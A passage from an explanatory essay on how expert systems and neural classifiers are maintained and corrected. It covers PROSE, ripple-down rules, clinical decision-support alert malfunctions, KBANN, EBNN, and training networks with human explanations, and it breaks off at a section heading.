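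Jon Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues report in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (1993) that some of the products they configured changed almost as fast as XCON's, at 40% to 50% a year. The team had read about Digital's difficulties and chose to store the knowledge differently, in a description logic, which is a language for defining categories by their properties. A program can then work out which categories an object belongs to and whether two descriptions contradict each other.

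One entry describes a shelf with seven slots, which "DS1 packs" (circuit boards that carry telephone lines) share with monitoring boards. In slightly simplified form, it reads:

DS1 packs ≤ 7 − monitoring packs

If an engineer asks for two monitoring packs, PROSE infers that the shelf can hold at most five DS1 packs. A second entry calculates how many DS1 packs the requested lines need. If they need six, the two results contradict each other, so PROSE reports the contradiction and the engineer decides which request to withdraw.

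An XCON rule about power supplies made the program install something, so its effect depended on which other rules had already fired. The entry about slots, by contrast, is true whenever anyone consults it. A separate search program selects what to try next, so a maintainer can correct the entry without thinking about the search. The language also checks the descriptions against each other when the knowledge base loads, and flags many inconsistencies before they can affect an order. The team compared this to a compiler that rejects a program for using the wrong type of data.

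The first serious test came soon after release, when AT&T made sweeping changes to the equipment. The team updated only the knowledge base, and the pricing, engineering and customer-service versions of PROSE all had the new information at once.

The language was limited in what it could express to keep this checking fast, much like the restricted version of Soar. It had no "not" and no true "or". The team managed without them, although they needed some hand-written functions. The knowledge base was only 15% of the code for the first product, so most of the software still needed conventional maintenance.

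Wright and colleagues were judging their own system, PROSE, about three years after they began it, and they don't measure the time per change. XCON's history shows why that is a weakness, since McDermott also called his own program "quite easy" to extend when it was young. The claim for PROSE is more credible than his because we can see where its advantage comes from, but we would need a record as long as XCON's to know how large the advantage was.

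### What the subject decides and what the format decides

The comparison suggests a rough way to divide up the work:

yearly upkeep = facts that change × edits per fact × time per edit

The first term depends on the subject, because a new disk drive brings new facts however a program stores them. The other two depend mostly on the representation, the form in which the program holds its knowledge. XCON did badly on both, because its near-duplicate rules required more edits and the hidden order of its rules made each edit slower. Digital intended its new language, RIME, to reduce the third term.

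Organising knowledge better can save a lot of maintenance work. If each change to XCON had taken half an hour instead of half a day, one person could have made all of a year's changes with time to spare. How the knowledge is organised matters much less if it hardly changes. Bobrow and colleagues thought in 1986 that writing knowledge directly into a Lisp program was reasonable for a small knowledge base that seldom needed changing.

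### Ripple-down rules

PROSE kept edits simple by restricting the language, whereas Paul Compton and his colleagues in Sydney restricted where a new rule could go. From 1984 until at least 1989, they had maintained Garvan ES1, a conventional expert system that added comments to laboratory reports for general practitioners. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, traces their method, ripple-down rules, to their frustration with that work. The method rests on the view that experts justify a conclusion in a particular context, so the program stores the context too.

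Richards explains the method with a toy system that identifies animals. It starts with a default rule that always applies and gives no useful answer.

1. The first case is an animal that croaks. The expert says it is a frog and picks croaking as the reason. The program adds "if it croaks, it is a frog" and stores this animal with the rule as its "cornerstone case".
2. The second case growls and has black spots. The frog rule doesn't apply, so the expert adds an alternative: "if it has black spots, it is a leopard."
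3. The third case croaks, has black spots and has short back legs. The program tries the frog rule first, finds that it applies, and answers "frog". It never reaches the leopard rule.
4. The expert says that this is a toad. The program compares it with the stored frog and finds two differences, the spots and the short legs.
5. The expert picks one, say the legs. The program attaches "if it has short back legs, it is a toad" as an exception to the frog rule and stores the toad with it.

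From then on, the program tries the toad rule only after the frog rule has applied. It still classifies the stored frog correctly because that frog lacks the feature the expert chose. A leopard with short legs is unaffected because the program never reaches the frog rule when classifying it. The expert therefore doesn't have to know what the other rules contain, whereas an XCON maintainer did. In the pure form of the method, nobody edits or deletes a rule.

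The protection is limited because the program compares the new case with only one stored frog, not with every frog it has identified correctly. If some of those frogs had short back legs, the program will now call them toads until an expert notices.

PEIRS, the successor to Garvan ES1, was the first ripple-down rules system in routine use, and the pathologists wrote the rules themselves. It grew to about 2,000 rules, at roughly three minutes per rule, or about 100 hours in total. *Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* (Compton, Peters and colleagues, 2006) describes a later commercial version. One laboratory using it added more than 16,000 rules in 29 months, or around 25 per working day, while the system interpreted about six million cases. At three minutes each, those rules would have taken about an hour and a quarter a day, much less time than XCON's 12 changes a day needed.

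Some of the difference comes from the task. A comment on a blood test doesn't use up a slot that another comment needs, whereas XCON's decisions constantly affected one another. The three-minute figure also excludes the preparation, in which an engineer decides what information each case contains and how the program receives it. A rule that corrects one narrow kind of report may also remove far fewer errors than an XCON rule did, so time per rule can make the method look more efficient than it is.

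The usual objection to ripple-down rules is redundancy. A rule applies only where the expert attached it, so the expert may have to enter the same knowledge again on another branch. Suppose the toy system has five rules, one for each of five animals, and the expert now wants it to say whether each is an amphibian or a mammal as well. Each rule needs an exception that gives the combined answer, which makes ten rules. A later version of the method, which can follow several branches and give several conclusions, needs eight. In terms of the formula, ripple-down rules reduce the time per edit but increase the edits per fact. This is worthwhile when an edit takes three minutes, as long as each fact does not recur on too many branches.

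Exceptions can also make the rules strange, even when the answers stay right. In the later version, the leopard rule also applies to the spotted toad. Richards points out that if the expert blocks it with an exception about short back legs, the system in effect defines a leopard as an animal with black spots that doesn't have short back legs. This works for the cases seen so far, but nobody would give it as a reason for calling something a leopard.

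### Keeping the reason with the rule

When William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, he noticed that they left out the reasons behind them. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983), he discusses a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The rule exists because the drug binds to growing bone and teeth and can discolour the teeth. MYCIN could follow the rule without knowing this, but a physician who knows the reason can see that stained teeth might be acceptable if a child's life is in danger and no other drug will work. A maintainer who knows the reason can also tell whether the rule should cover a new, related drug.

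Other reasons had nothing to do with medicine. One MYCIN rule checked that the patient was an adult before it checked for alcoholism, so that the program would not ask whether a small child was an alcoholic. A maintainer could easily mistake the age check for a medical claim, and either delete it as irrelevant or copy it into rules where it made no sense. To prevent this, Clancey stored such strategies separately from the facts about diseases when he rebuilt MYCIN as NEOMYCIN.

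This kind of record was uneven in PROSE. Its developers could attach a line of English to each entry. The line for the entry on slots gives a real reason, that there are seven slots for both kinds of pack, but the line for the other entry describes it only as a formula for calculating the number of packs. Some of AT&T's ordering rules came from the physical structure of a product and others from marketing decisions. The company could drop a marketing rule in an afternoon, but dropping a physical one would produce equipment that the factory couldn't assemble. A maintainer can't tell from the formula alone which kind of rule it is.

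Neches, Swartout and Moore went further in *Enhanced Maintenance and Explanation of Expert Systems Through Explicit Models of Their Development* (1985). They argued that expert systems were hard both to explain and to maintain because the reasoning behind their design was missing from the program. In their Explainable Expert System, people write facts about the subject and general principles for solving problems in it. A program then derives the working system from these and records each step of the derivation.

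Swartout's earlier work on the heart drug digitalis shows why this could help. One principle is that the program should look for any condition that makes the drug more dangerous and reduce the dose if it finds one. The program stores separately the fact that low potassium is such a condition, and combines the two into a specific check on the patient's potassium. If researchers discover another such condition, someone adds one fact and the program derives the new check. Revising the principle also takes only one edit, after which the program derives all the checks again.

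Like explanation-based learning, this approach works only as well as the general theory behind it. People also have to write that theory out first, and many experts had found even specific rules hard to state. The Explainable Expert System was a research project, so it left no maintenance record to compare with XCON's. The argument for storing reasons is good, but it remained mostly untested in this period.

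### Alerts that stopped without anyone noticing

Rule-based systems remained in use after the 1980s. *Generative artificial intelligence in graduate medical education* describes most current decision support for clinicians as rule-based expert systems that display alerts. Hospitals therefore have a more recent record of upkeep, and it covers more than the formula above, which counts only the edits that somebody knows to make.

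Adam Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, found their first case by accident. Amiodarone, a heart drug, can harm the thyroid, so the system at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had a rule that suggested a thyroid test for patients who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. In February 2013 one of the researchers was demonstrating the rule when the suggestion failed to appear for several test patients.

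In November 2009 someone had changed the drug's internal code from 40 to 7099, but the rule still checked for 40. The alerts declined gradually, because existing patients kept the old code until they came off the drug, and new patients would not have triggered the alert in their first year anyway. The researchers estimate that about 9,800 alerts, 29% of the expected number, were missing by the time they found the fault. They fixed it the next day.

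They then plotted how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had appeared. A reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had been faulty for 850 days. Someone had added conditions on the patient's sex and smoking status without specifying which values should count, so the system treated both as false for every child. The fault suppressed an estimated 177,000 alerts, although several could have been for the same child.

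The hospital required its knowledge engineers to record every change and the reason for it in a separate database, but the database had no entry for this rule since 2006. A software fault had also scrambled the automatic log, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened. They suspect that an engineer opened the wrong rule. Someone later removed the two conditions, again without recording it. Requiring engineers to record their reasons is evidently not enough if they can change a rule without doing so.

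By contrast, users quickly noticed alerts that appeared when they shouldn't. After one software upgrade, the system suggested a mammogram for a two-month-old boy, and many users complained immediately. When a separate drug database failed, the system began recommending aspirin and similar drugs to patients already taking them. Users noticed almost at once, though the staff needed several weeks to find the cause.

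Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, a small and unrepresentative sample. Of these, 27 had seen such malfunctions at their own organisations, and 19 saw them at least once a year. User reports were the most common way of discovering a fault, mentioned by 24 officers, so alerts that silently stopped are probably undercounted.

Later studies found similar faults elsewhere. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) found that the same patterns recurred across organisations and record systems, including changed codes, software upgrades and moves between computing environments. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases that involved how a patient takes a drug. A common cause was a list that included routes by which a drug doesn't reach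 the whole body. These cases produced both false alerts and missing ones.

In most of these examples, a rule stopped matching the data around it, but at the Mayo Clinic a rule caused trouble even though its logic and data were sound. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupted hospital staff in the first half of 2023. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of the times staff dismissed an alert without acting on it.

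One of the 11 alerts warned that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. Dismissals rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site. Technical staff found no error in the rule and no recent change to it, but at about that time the clinic had stopped requiring masks except around high-risk patients. The alert was also originally a tool for infection-control administrators and was later redirected to nurses, who felt this kind of surveillance wasn't their job.

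The clinic had a panel of more than 30 specialists to review its alerts, but the panel had no record of this. Its members didn't know the alert, so the researchers had to run focus groups to learn what it was for. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended sending it silently to the administrators instead. They also concluded that every alert needs someone in the clinical practice who stays responsible for it after launch.

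## What happened when faulty rules were combined with neural networks?

In the expert systems described so far, a person usually had to find and repair each faulty rule. From the late 1980s, several groups gave this job to learning algorithms. In this approach, called theory refinement, people supplied roughly correct rules and the algorithm revised them to fit cases with known answers.

Rough rules are much easier to get than finished ones. *Combining Symbolic and Connectionist Learning Methods to Refine Certainty-Factor Rule-Bases* (Mahoney, 1996) describes a team of five at the US tax authority who easily decided which tax returns to audit and rarely disagreed. They took just over two years to write rules for the same decision, and the rules still made mistakes on up to 10% of returns. Researchers hoped to start with rough rules and use examples to make most of the corrections.

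### Turning a rule into a unit

KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks) translated a set of rules into a neural network and then trained the network. Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, tested it on two problems from genetics. One was to recognise promoters, which are short stretches of DNA just before the start of a gene. A colleague had derived 14 rules for this from the biological literature. One of them says that a sequence has a "minus-10" region, one of the signs of a promoter, if it has a T at position −12, an A at −11 and a T at −7. (The letters stand for DNA's chemical building blocks, and the positions count back from the start of the gene.)

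In the network, each fact becomes an input unit with a value of 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Each conclusion becomes a unit that calculates

activation = 1 / (1 + e^−(weighted sum of inputs − bias))

The bias works as a threshold. The activation is close to 1 if the weighted sum is well above the bias, and close to 0 if it is well below.

KBANN normally gives a weight of 4 to each condition that must be true and −4 to each condition that must be false. For an AND rule with P conditions that must be true, it sets the bias to 4 × (P − ½). The minus-10 rule has three, so its bias is 10:

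| Conditions met | Weighted sum − bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 12 − 10 = 2 | 0.88 |
| Two | 8 − 10 = −2 | 0.12 |
| One | 4 − 10 = −6 | 0.002 |

For an OR, the bias is always 2, so a single true input is enough to activate the unit (4 − 2 = 2, which again gives 0.88). The biologists' rules include four alternative patterns for a minus-10 region. KBANN makes an AND unit for each pattern and connects all four to one OR unit. If it connected every condition directly to a single unit, conditions from different patterns could together activate that unit even though no pattern was complete.

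At this stage the network gives the same answers as the rules. KBANN then adds connections with weights near zero, including some from facts the rules don't use, so the network can learn to use those facts if they matter.

### What training changes

KBANN trains the network with backpropagation, a standard algorithm that adjusts both the weights and the biases. If many real promoters meet only two of the three conditions in the minus-10 rule, training might lower the bias from 10 to 6. Two matches would then give 8 − 6 = 2 and an activation of 0.88, while one match would give only 0.12. The rule would then require at least two of the three conditions instead of all three. Training can also make one letter count for more than another, or reduce a condition's weight to almost zero.

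The human rule therefore only sets the starting point, and the data can override it. The usual measure of error made this difficult because KBANN's networks start with outputs close to 0 or 1. If a network outputs 0.01 when the right answer is 1, that measure produces hardly any correction. Towell and Shavlik used cross-entropy instead, which makes the correction in this case more than a hundred times larger.

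They also considered an extra penalty that grows as the weights move away from their original values. It would have made the rules harder to override and the trained network easier to interpret, but they didn't use it in their published experiments.

### Rules that recognised no promoters

The promoter data consisted of 106 sequences, half of them promoters. The original rules required so many exact matches that they rejected every sequence, so their accuracy was 50%.

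These rules still helped the network a great deal. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Molecular Biology (Promoter Gene Sequences)* (1990) reports an early test that left out each of 106 sequences in turn, trained each system on the other 105, and tested it on the one left out. KBANN made 4 errors and an ordinary network made 8. KBANN's error rate was about 20 percentage points lower than the ordinary network's with small training sets, but only about four points lower with 80 examples. KBANN needed about 15 examples to come within five points of its final error rate, while the ordinary network needed more than 50.

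Towell and Shavlik tried to find out which part of the rules was responsible for KBANN's advantage. A network with KBANN's pattern of connections but random weights did no better than an ordinary one. An ordinary network connected mainly to the inputs that the rules mentioned did somewhat better, but still not as well as KBANN. KBANN seems to have benefited from the rules' information about both which inputs mattered and how they combined.

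Towell and Shavlik also damaged the rules on purpose. Adding irrelevant conditions did little harm, even with one added for every two original conditions. Reversing conditions, so that a rule required the opposite of what it should, did much more. With 30% of the conditions reversed, KBANN did worse than a network with no rules. This makes sense because training only has to shrink the weight of an irrelevant condition, but it has to change the sign of a reversed one's weight. Deleting rules also did harm, and KBANN kept its advantage only with up to 10% of them deleted, which is about one rule in a set of 14. They advised including anything that might be useful, but thought it "better to say nothing than something that is absolutely false".

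### How much of this was the network's doing?

The rules may have been much better than their 50% accuracy suggests. In *On the Informativeness of the DNA Promoter Sequences Domain Theory*, Ortega edited them by hand. He removed a requirement about the DNA's "conformation", which had weak biological support, and allowed each remaining pattern to match with some of its conditions unmet.

| Unmet conditions allowed per pattern | Promoters missed (of 53) | False alarms (of 53) | Accuracy |
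|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 0 | 53.8% |
| 1 | 28 | 0 | 73.6% |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 93.4% |
| 3 | 0 | 16 | 84.9% |
| 4 | 0 | 44 | 58.5% |

When the rules allowed two unmet conditions, they were about as accurate as the best learning systems of the time. The biologists had identified the right evidence, but the rules' main fault was requiring all of it. The formula for combining conditions may have similarly limited the accuracy of the soybean rules.

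The 93.4% slightly overstates the method's accuracy, since Ortega found the best setting by looking at all 106 sequences. When a program chose the setting from ten training examples, accuracy averaged 88.7% on other sequences. The idea of dropping the conformation requirement also came partly from earlier experiments with learning systems, although a biologist supported it. Even so, a program could get most of the improvement by adjusting a single number. This strengthens the evidence that people's reasons can be valuable even when the program built from them fails completely, but it makes the promoter task less convincing as evidence for neural networks in particular.

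### Revising rules without losing them

After KBANN trains a network, a person can no longer look up a rule and edit it. Some researchers developed ways to extract readable rules from trained networks, and others avoided the problem by revising the rules directly.

The EITHER system, from the University of Texas, kept its rules in IF-THEN form. It sorted the training examples into those the rules got right and those they got wrong, and traced each error to the part of the rule base responsible. A standard learning program then worked out what to add or remove. RAPTURE, Mahoney's system, used rules with certainty factors like MYCIN's. It treated each certainty factor as a connection weight and adjusted it with a version of backpropagation. If that was not enough, it added new conditions and intermediate conclusions. People could read the revised rules directly from the finished network.

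On the 106 promoter sequences, RAPTURE was more than 90% accurate after 20 training examples. EITHER and an ordinary neural network never reached that level, even with 90 examples. Mahoney blames EITHER's strict logic, which couldn't add up partial evidence. RAPTURE never needed to add anything to the promoter rules, only to adjust their certainty factors, which supports Ortega's view that the rules already contained the right ingredients.

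### Explanations as slopes

KBANN used human rules but didn't explain individual examples. Explanation-based neural network learning (EBNN) did explain them, using networks trained on earlier experience instead of human rules. Mitchell and Thrun, in *Explanation-Based Neural Network Learning for Robot Control*, tried it on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting the walls or an obstacle. For each of the robot's five possible actions, a network had already learned to predict the resulting situation. These five networks served as the domain theory. The robot then had to learn how much reward to expect from each action in each situation, so that it could choose the best action.

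After each training run, the program went through three steps:

1. It explained the run by using the networks to predict each situation from the one before.
2. It analysed the explanation by calculating how much the final reward would change if any feature of an earlier situation changed slightly. These rates of change are slopes.
3. It fitted the new function to the observed rewards and to the slopes.

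Suppose the robot starts a run 2 metres from the obstacle and earns a reward of 0.6. That reward alone doesn't show what would happen at 2.1 metres. If the explanation gives a slope of 0.3 per metre, the expected reward there is about 0.63, so one example also provides information about nearby distances. A slope of zero means that a feature doesn't matter, so slopes are a graded version of what symbolic explanation-based learning does when it drops an irrelevant fact, such as who owns the box. Thrun and Mitchell (1993) report in *Integrating Inductive Neural Network Learning and Explanation-Based Learning* that EBNN needed significantly fewer training examples than learning from rewards alone.

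A poor domain theory gives misleading slopes, so EBNN checks its predictions against what the robot actually observed. The accuracy of one step is

accuracy = 1 − (prediction error / maximum prediction error)

The slope for each situation is weighted by the product of the accuracies from that point to the end of the run. If the three steps of a run have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the slope for the last step gets a weight of 0.5, the middle one gets 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the first gets 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. The observed rewards keep their full weight.

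Mitchell and Thrun compared nine domain theories, whose networks had been trained on between 5 and 8,192 examples per action. The robot learned faster with better theories, and with the worst ones it did about as well as with no theory. KBANN, by contrast, did worse than an ordinary network when its rules were badly wrong.

The evidence is thin because each curve averages only three runs in a simple simulated world with no randomness. The part of the system that fitted the slopes stored the examples and fitted a curve to the three nearest ones, instead of using a neural network. This worked better than a network in this test, though the researchers say they also used a network successfully on a real robot.

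A more basic problem is that accurate predictions don't guarantee accurate slopes. A network can predict the next situation correctly by relying on a shortcut, and EBNN would then give its misleading slopes a high weight. Mitchell and Thrun acknowledged that the weighting was a heuristic and left open how widely it would work. The weighting also requires a theory that makes predictions the program can check. Later researchers penalised a network when its gradients (slopes) didn't match the features that people had marked, but a mark on an image makes no prediction to check, so a program can't judge the mark's reliability this way.

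### When the examples outgrew the rules

KBANN's second genetics problem was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell uses to make protein and the parts it cuts out. This problem had far more data, with 3,190 examples. The 23 main rules classified 61% of them correctly, mostly by rejecting examples that were not junctions. With small training sets, KBANN's error rate was again about 20 points lower than an ordinary network's. With the largest set, of around 2,400 examples, it was two points higher than the ordinary network's.

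Towell and Shavlik suggest two explanations. The rules were sparse and gave the network few useful intermediate conclusions, or they may have kept it close to a worse solution than it could have found without them. The ordinary network did better only when it had plenty of data, as the second explanation predicts. RAPTURE's results on soybean diseases show a milder version of the same pattern. Starting from the pathologists' rules, it did significantly better than other systems when training examples were few, but with many examples most systems were about equally accurate.

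Mooney and Shavlik concede in *A Recap of Early Work on Theory and Knowledge Refinement* (2021) that this research never had the lasting impact of some other work from the period. They don't say why, but these results suggest a likely reason is that rules were useful mainly as a substitute for examples, so they lost much of their value wherever labelled data became plentiful.

The methods also needed rules in a restricted form. KBANN couldn't accept rules that contained variables or referred back to themselves, and its rules had to rest ultimately on facts that the network received as inputs. DNA meets this last requirement because every position holds one of four letters, but a network that receives only the pixels of a photograph has no input unit for "mildew on the upper surface of the leaf". XCON's thousands of interacting rules about cabinets and power supplies would have been even harder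 to translate. The experiments therefore show that data can repair a small set of rules once, but they don't show that it can keep a large set correct for years while the facts change.

More data helps less with rare exceptions, however. Towell and Shavlik point out that even a large set of examples may include few or none of them, whereas a person can write a rule for one directly. Rare exceptions also made XCON's rule base so large. Mooney and Shavlik add that people can supply new rules partway through training. For example, someone who sees a robot make a mistake can write a rule and add it to the network.

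## How well do human explanations correct a neural classifier?

Rules like KBANN's don't suit photographs, because nobody can write useful rules about single pixels. But people can point to the part of a photograph that shouldn't matter, or say in a sentence what a model got wrong, and researchers have trained networks on both kinds of reason. The first tests used small models and shortcuts that the researchers had planted. Their results were impressive, but later results are more mixed.

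### Penalising the wrong features

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a penalty for wrong reasons to the usual training error:

```
loss =   Σ_n Σ_k  −y_nk log(ŷ_nk)                       right answers
       + λ1 Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log(ŷ_nk))²     right reasons
       + λ2 Σ_i θ_i²                                    small weights
```

In this formula, n counts the examples, k the classes and d the input features. In the first line, y_nk is 1 if k is the correct class for example n and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_nk is the probability the model gives class k. This line grows when the model gives the correct class a low probability. In the second line, A_nd is 1 if a person marked feature d as irrelevant in example n and 0 otherwise. This line penalizes the square of the model's gradient for each marked feature. The gradient is how fast the logs of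 the model's probabilities change as that feature changes. The third line is a standard penalty on large weights (θ_i), and λ1 and λ2 set how much the last two lines count.

Explanation-based neural network learning also fitted slopes in 1993, but it took them from other networks, whereas here a person decides which slopes should be zero. Ross and colleagues put no penalty on the relevant features. Their slopes should often be small too, wherever the model is far from changing its answer, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

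Suppose a model has two features, a shadow on a lung scan (x1) and a watermark (x2), each either 0 or 1. In the training data, every diseased patient has both and every healthy patient has neither. The model calculates z = w1·x1 + w2·x2 − 2, and its probability of disease is p = 1 / (1 + e^−z). Two choices of weights fit the training data equally well:

| Patient | Model A (w1 = 1, w2 = 3) | Model B (w1 = 4, w2 = 0) |
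|---|---|---|
| Diseased, shadow and watermark (in training) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Healthy, neither (in training) | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Diseased, shadow only (new) | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Healthy, watermark only (new) | 0.73 | 0.12 |

Both models have an error of 0.13 per training patient, so the labels alone cannot distinguish them, although Model A gets both new patients wrong. Suppose someone then marks the watermark as irrelevant. With two classes, the slope for the watermark is w2 × (1 − 2p). For the diseased training patient, Model A's slope is 3 × (1 − 1.76) = −2.28, whose square is 5.2, and Model B's slope is zero. With λ1 at 0.1, and leaving out the small third term, Model A's loss rises to 0.65 and Model B's stays at 0.13. Training therefore moves the weights towards Model B.

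Ross and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner of each image. The square's shade matched the digit in training and was random in the test. An ordinary network got 55% of the test images right, while the same network got 96% on digits without squares. When training penalized reliance on the squares, accuracy returned to the level reached without them.

This was close to an ideal case, because the researchers had added the squares and could mark every one exactly. On a simpler task with coloured pixels, they needed about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the data, to move the network from one rule to another. Fifty were enough if every training batch included some marked images.

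Choosing λ1 is awkward because developers usually pick such settings by checking accuracy on held-out data, which often contain the same shortcut, so a model that uses it scores higher. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ1 until the first two terms of the loss are about the same size. If λ1 is much higher, the labels have little effect on training and the model does no better than guessing.

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, raise a more basic objection. People who already know where a shortcut is can remove it from the images and train on clean data, which is simpler and works better. The penalty makes most sense when the shortcut is hard to remove, or when the marks are too rough to justify deleting everything inside them.

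### Correcting the model in a loop

Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, let people find the wrong reasons as training goes on. Their method, called CAIPI, repeats five steps:

1. The program picks an unlabelled example, usually one whose label would be especially informative.
2. The model predicts a label. A separate program, LIME, varies parts of the input to find which ones influenced the prediction most, and shows them to the user.
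3. If the label is wrong, the user corrects it. If the label is right but the explanation includes something irrelevant, the user marks that part.
4. The program copies the example several times, randomises the marked part in each copy and keeps the label.
5. The model trains again with the copies included.

Like TEIRESIAS, CAIPI starts from one case and an explanation, but it turns the correction into more training data instead of a rule, so it works with any kind of classifier. It adds copies of the example that keep the correct label but change the part the user marked as irrelevant. Because that part doesn't predict the label in the copies, the model is less likely to rely on it.

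Teso and Kersting tested the copies on pictures of clothing with the same kind of grey square:

| Correction | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | 48.2% |
| One altered copy per image | 93.8% | 82.1% |
| Three altered copies | 92.2% | 85.1% |
| Five altered copies | 92.4% | 85.8% |
| Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty | 89.8% | 85.3% |

Adding one altered copy of each training image removed most of the damage. A program made these copies, with the square in exactly the right place, so this experiment didn't test the loop or corrections made by hand. In the other accuracy tests, the corrections came from simulated users who never made a mistake or missed an irrelevant part.

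The study's only human participants were 17 students, who watched a model learn and said whether they believed it had found the correct rule. About 35% believed so when they saw only its answers, 65% when its explanations settled on the correct rule, and 12% when they didn't. The explanations clearly affected the students' trust, but the study did not measure how well people would have corrected the model.

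### Shortcuts that nobody is looking for

A person can mark a shortcut only after noticing it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined whether explanations let people notice shortcuts. They trained models on dog photographs and X-rays with an added hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on one of these features if adding it to an image switched the model's answer to the matching class more than 85% of the time.

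Attributions highlighted the tag and the stripes if someone looked at images containing them. No attribution method reliably exposed the blur. Attributions also highlighted the tag in models that did not rely on it, so a user could spend time correcting a fault the model did not have. XCON's maintainers also dealt with many false alarms, but they could look up the rule responsible.

The researchers then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Each person rated a dog classifier from 1 (definitely would not recommend it) to 5 (definitely would). The median rating for a model that relied on a shortcut was 4 without explanations and 3 with each of three kinds of explanation, so people became more doubtful but didn't reject the model. Even when the researchers warned people about possible shortcuts, only one kind brought the median down to 2. That kind measures how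 much a model depends on a concept, such as stripes, that the user has to name first.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. But the experiment with real users is more relevant to someone choosing what to correct. An expert who reviewed R1's output could see that a cabinet was wrong, whereas a shortcut usually gives right answers until the data change, so there may be no mistake to start from.

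### When the attribution moves and the answers don't

Finding the shortcut isn't always enough either, because a correction can shift attributions without improving accuracy much, as Dembinsky and colleagues' clothing tests showed. Tao and Shokri found that Ross and colleagues' penalty rarely did better than training on labels alone. With 100 simple drawings of foxes and cats, for instance, average accuracy was 60.1% with the penalty and 62.1% without it. The penalty did help on photographs of two similar bird species.

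They suggest two causes. An attribution only estimates what a model relies on, so a network can sometimes produce the desired attribution without changing its behaviour much. The two parts of the loss can also push the same weight in opposite directions, so it hardly changes.

Their own method pursues the two goals in separate, alternating steps. First, the network trains on the labels as usual. Then it receives the same image with everything blanked out except the region a person marked, and an extra layer learns to make the features of the full image resemble those of the marked region. This layer sits between the part of the network that detects features and the part that makes the decision, so the correction changes the features used to make the decision.

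Annotators can also mark the wrong features. Gao and colleagues note that they are much more likely to make mistakes when marking features than when giving labels, for example by drawing a rough outline that cuts off part of an object. A model that follows such an outline may learn to ignore something important. Gao and colleagues also say that most studies measure the quality of explanations separately from the accuracy of predictions, which makes it easy to miss when a correction improves only the explanations.

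### Turning sentences into rules

A written explanation can cover many examples if a program can work out where it applies. *Refining Language Models with Compositional Explanations* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that does this for text. An annotator reads a sentence, sees which words influenced the model, and describes the mistake. One model gave too little weight to "distressing" in a sentence that called something more distressing than attractive. The annotator wrote that a negative word came just before "than" and a positive word just after it, and that the negative word should count for more.

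A parser that recognised 301 common expressions turned each explanation into a logical rule. Annotators could reword an explanation until the parser accepted it. The system then searched unlabelled sentences for matches, including looser ones, such as a phrase with "depressing" and "entertaining". Each match gave the model a probable label and a target for its attributions.

The researchers used these rules to adapt classifiers to new kinds of text, and compared the rules with ordinary labels that would have taken the same time to collect. The scores below are F1 scores for BERT-Large, a language model from 2018. F1 reaches 100 only if a classifier finds every item it should and flags no others.

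| Task | Before | Labels, best method | Explanations | Labels for all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, first source | 31.4 | 43.3 | 46.1 | 52.5 |
| Hate speech, second source | 41.9 | 48.8 | 52.2 | 53.8 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 87.7 | 89.4 | 90.3 | 94.4 |

Explanations did better each time, although the difference in the first row could be due to chance. The rules were crude, and on hate speech at least a quarter of the labels from strict matching were wrong. As with KBANN, the rules still helped because training could override their errors.

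The benefit per explanation fell quickly. In a test with a smaller version of BERT, ten explanations raised the score on the first task from 29.5 to 45.6, and another 24 raised it only to 48.2. About 1,400 random posts, which the researchers added as examples of ordinary speech, also contributed to the first increase. On the second task, the corrections also lowered BERT-Large's score from 59.5 to 49.0 on the text it had originally learned from. Training on ordinary labels caused a similar fall.

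### What an explanation adds to a label

Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal studied when explanations give a model information it could not learn from labels. In the artificial task in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, each sequence contained one of 500 code numbers, which determined which integers the model had to count. With 5,000 training examples, a system that retrieved explanations from similar examples was over 98% accurate. Without explanations, accuracy was about 62% with 5,000 examples and 87% with 50,000. But when there were only a few codes, the model learned what they meant from the labels and did as well without explanations.

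On three real language datasets, looking up human explanations produced no statistically significant improvement at any training size. The differences ranged from a loss of 0.35 points to a gain of 0.63. On one dataset, going from 5,000 to 10,000 labelled examples added 1.28 points. The models may already have learned what the explanations said, or the explanations may have been too specific to help with other examples.

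In the artificial task, however, telling the model which integers mattered did not make it choose the right feature more often when that feature and a misleading one always agreed in training. The lung example above has the same structure. A gradient penalty can help there because it changes the training objective. The model has to interpret extra text, and if the intended reading and a mistaken one both fit the labels, training does not favor the intended one.

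### Sincere reasons that made predictions worse

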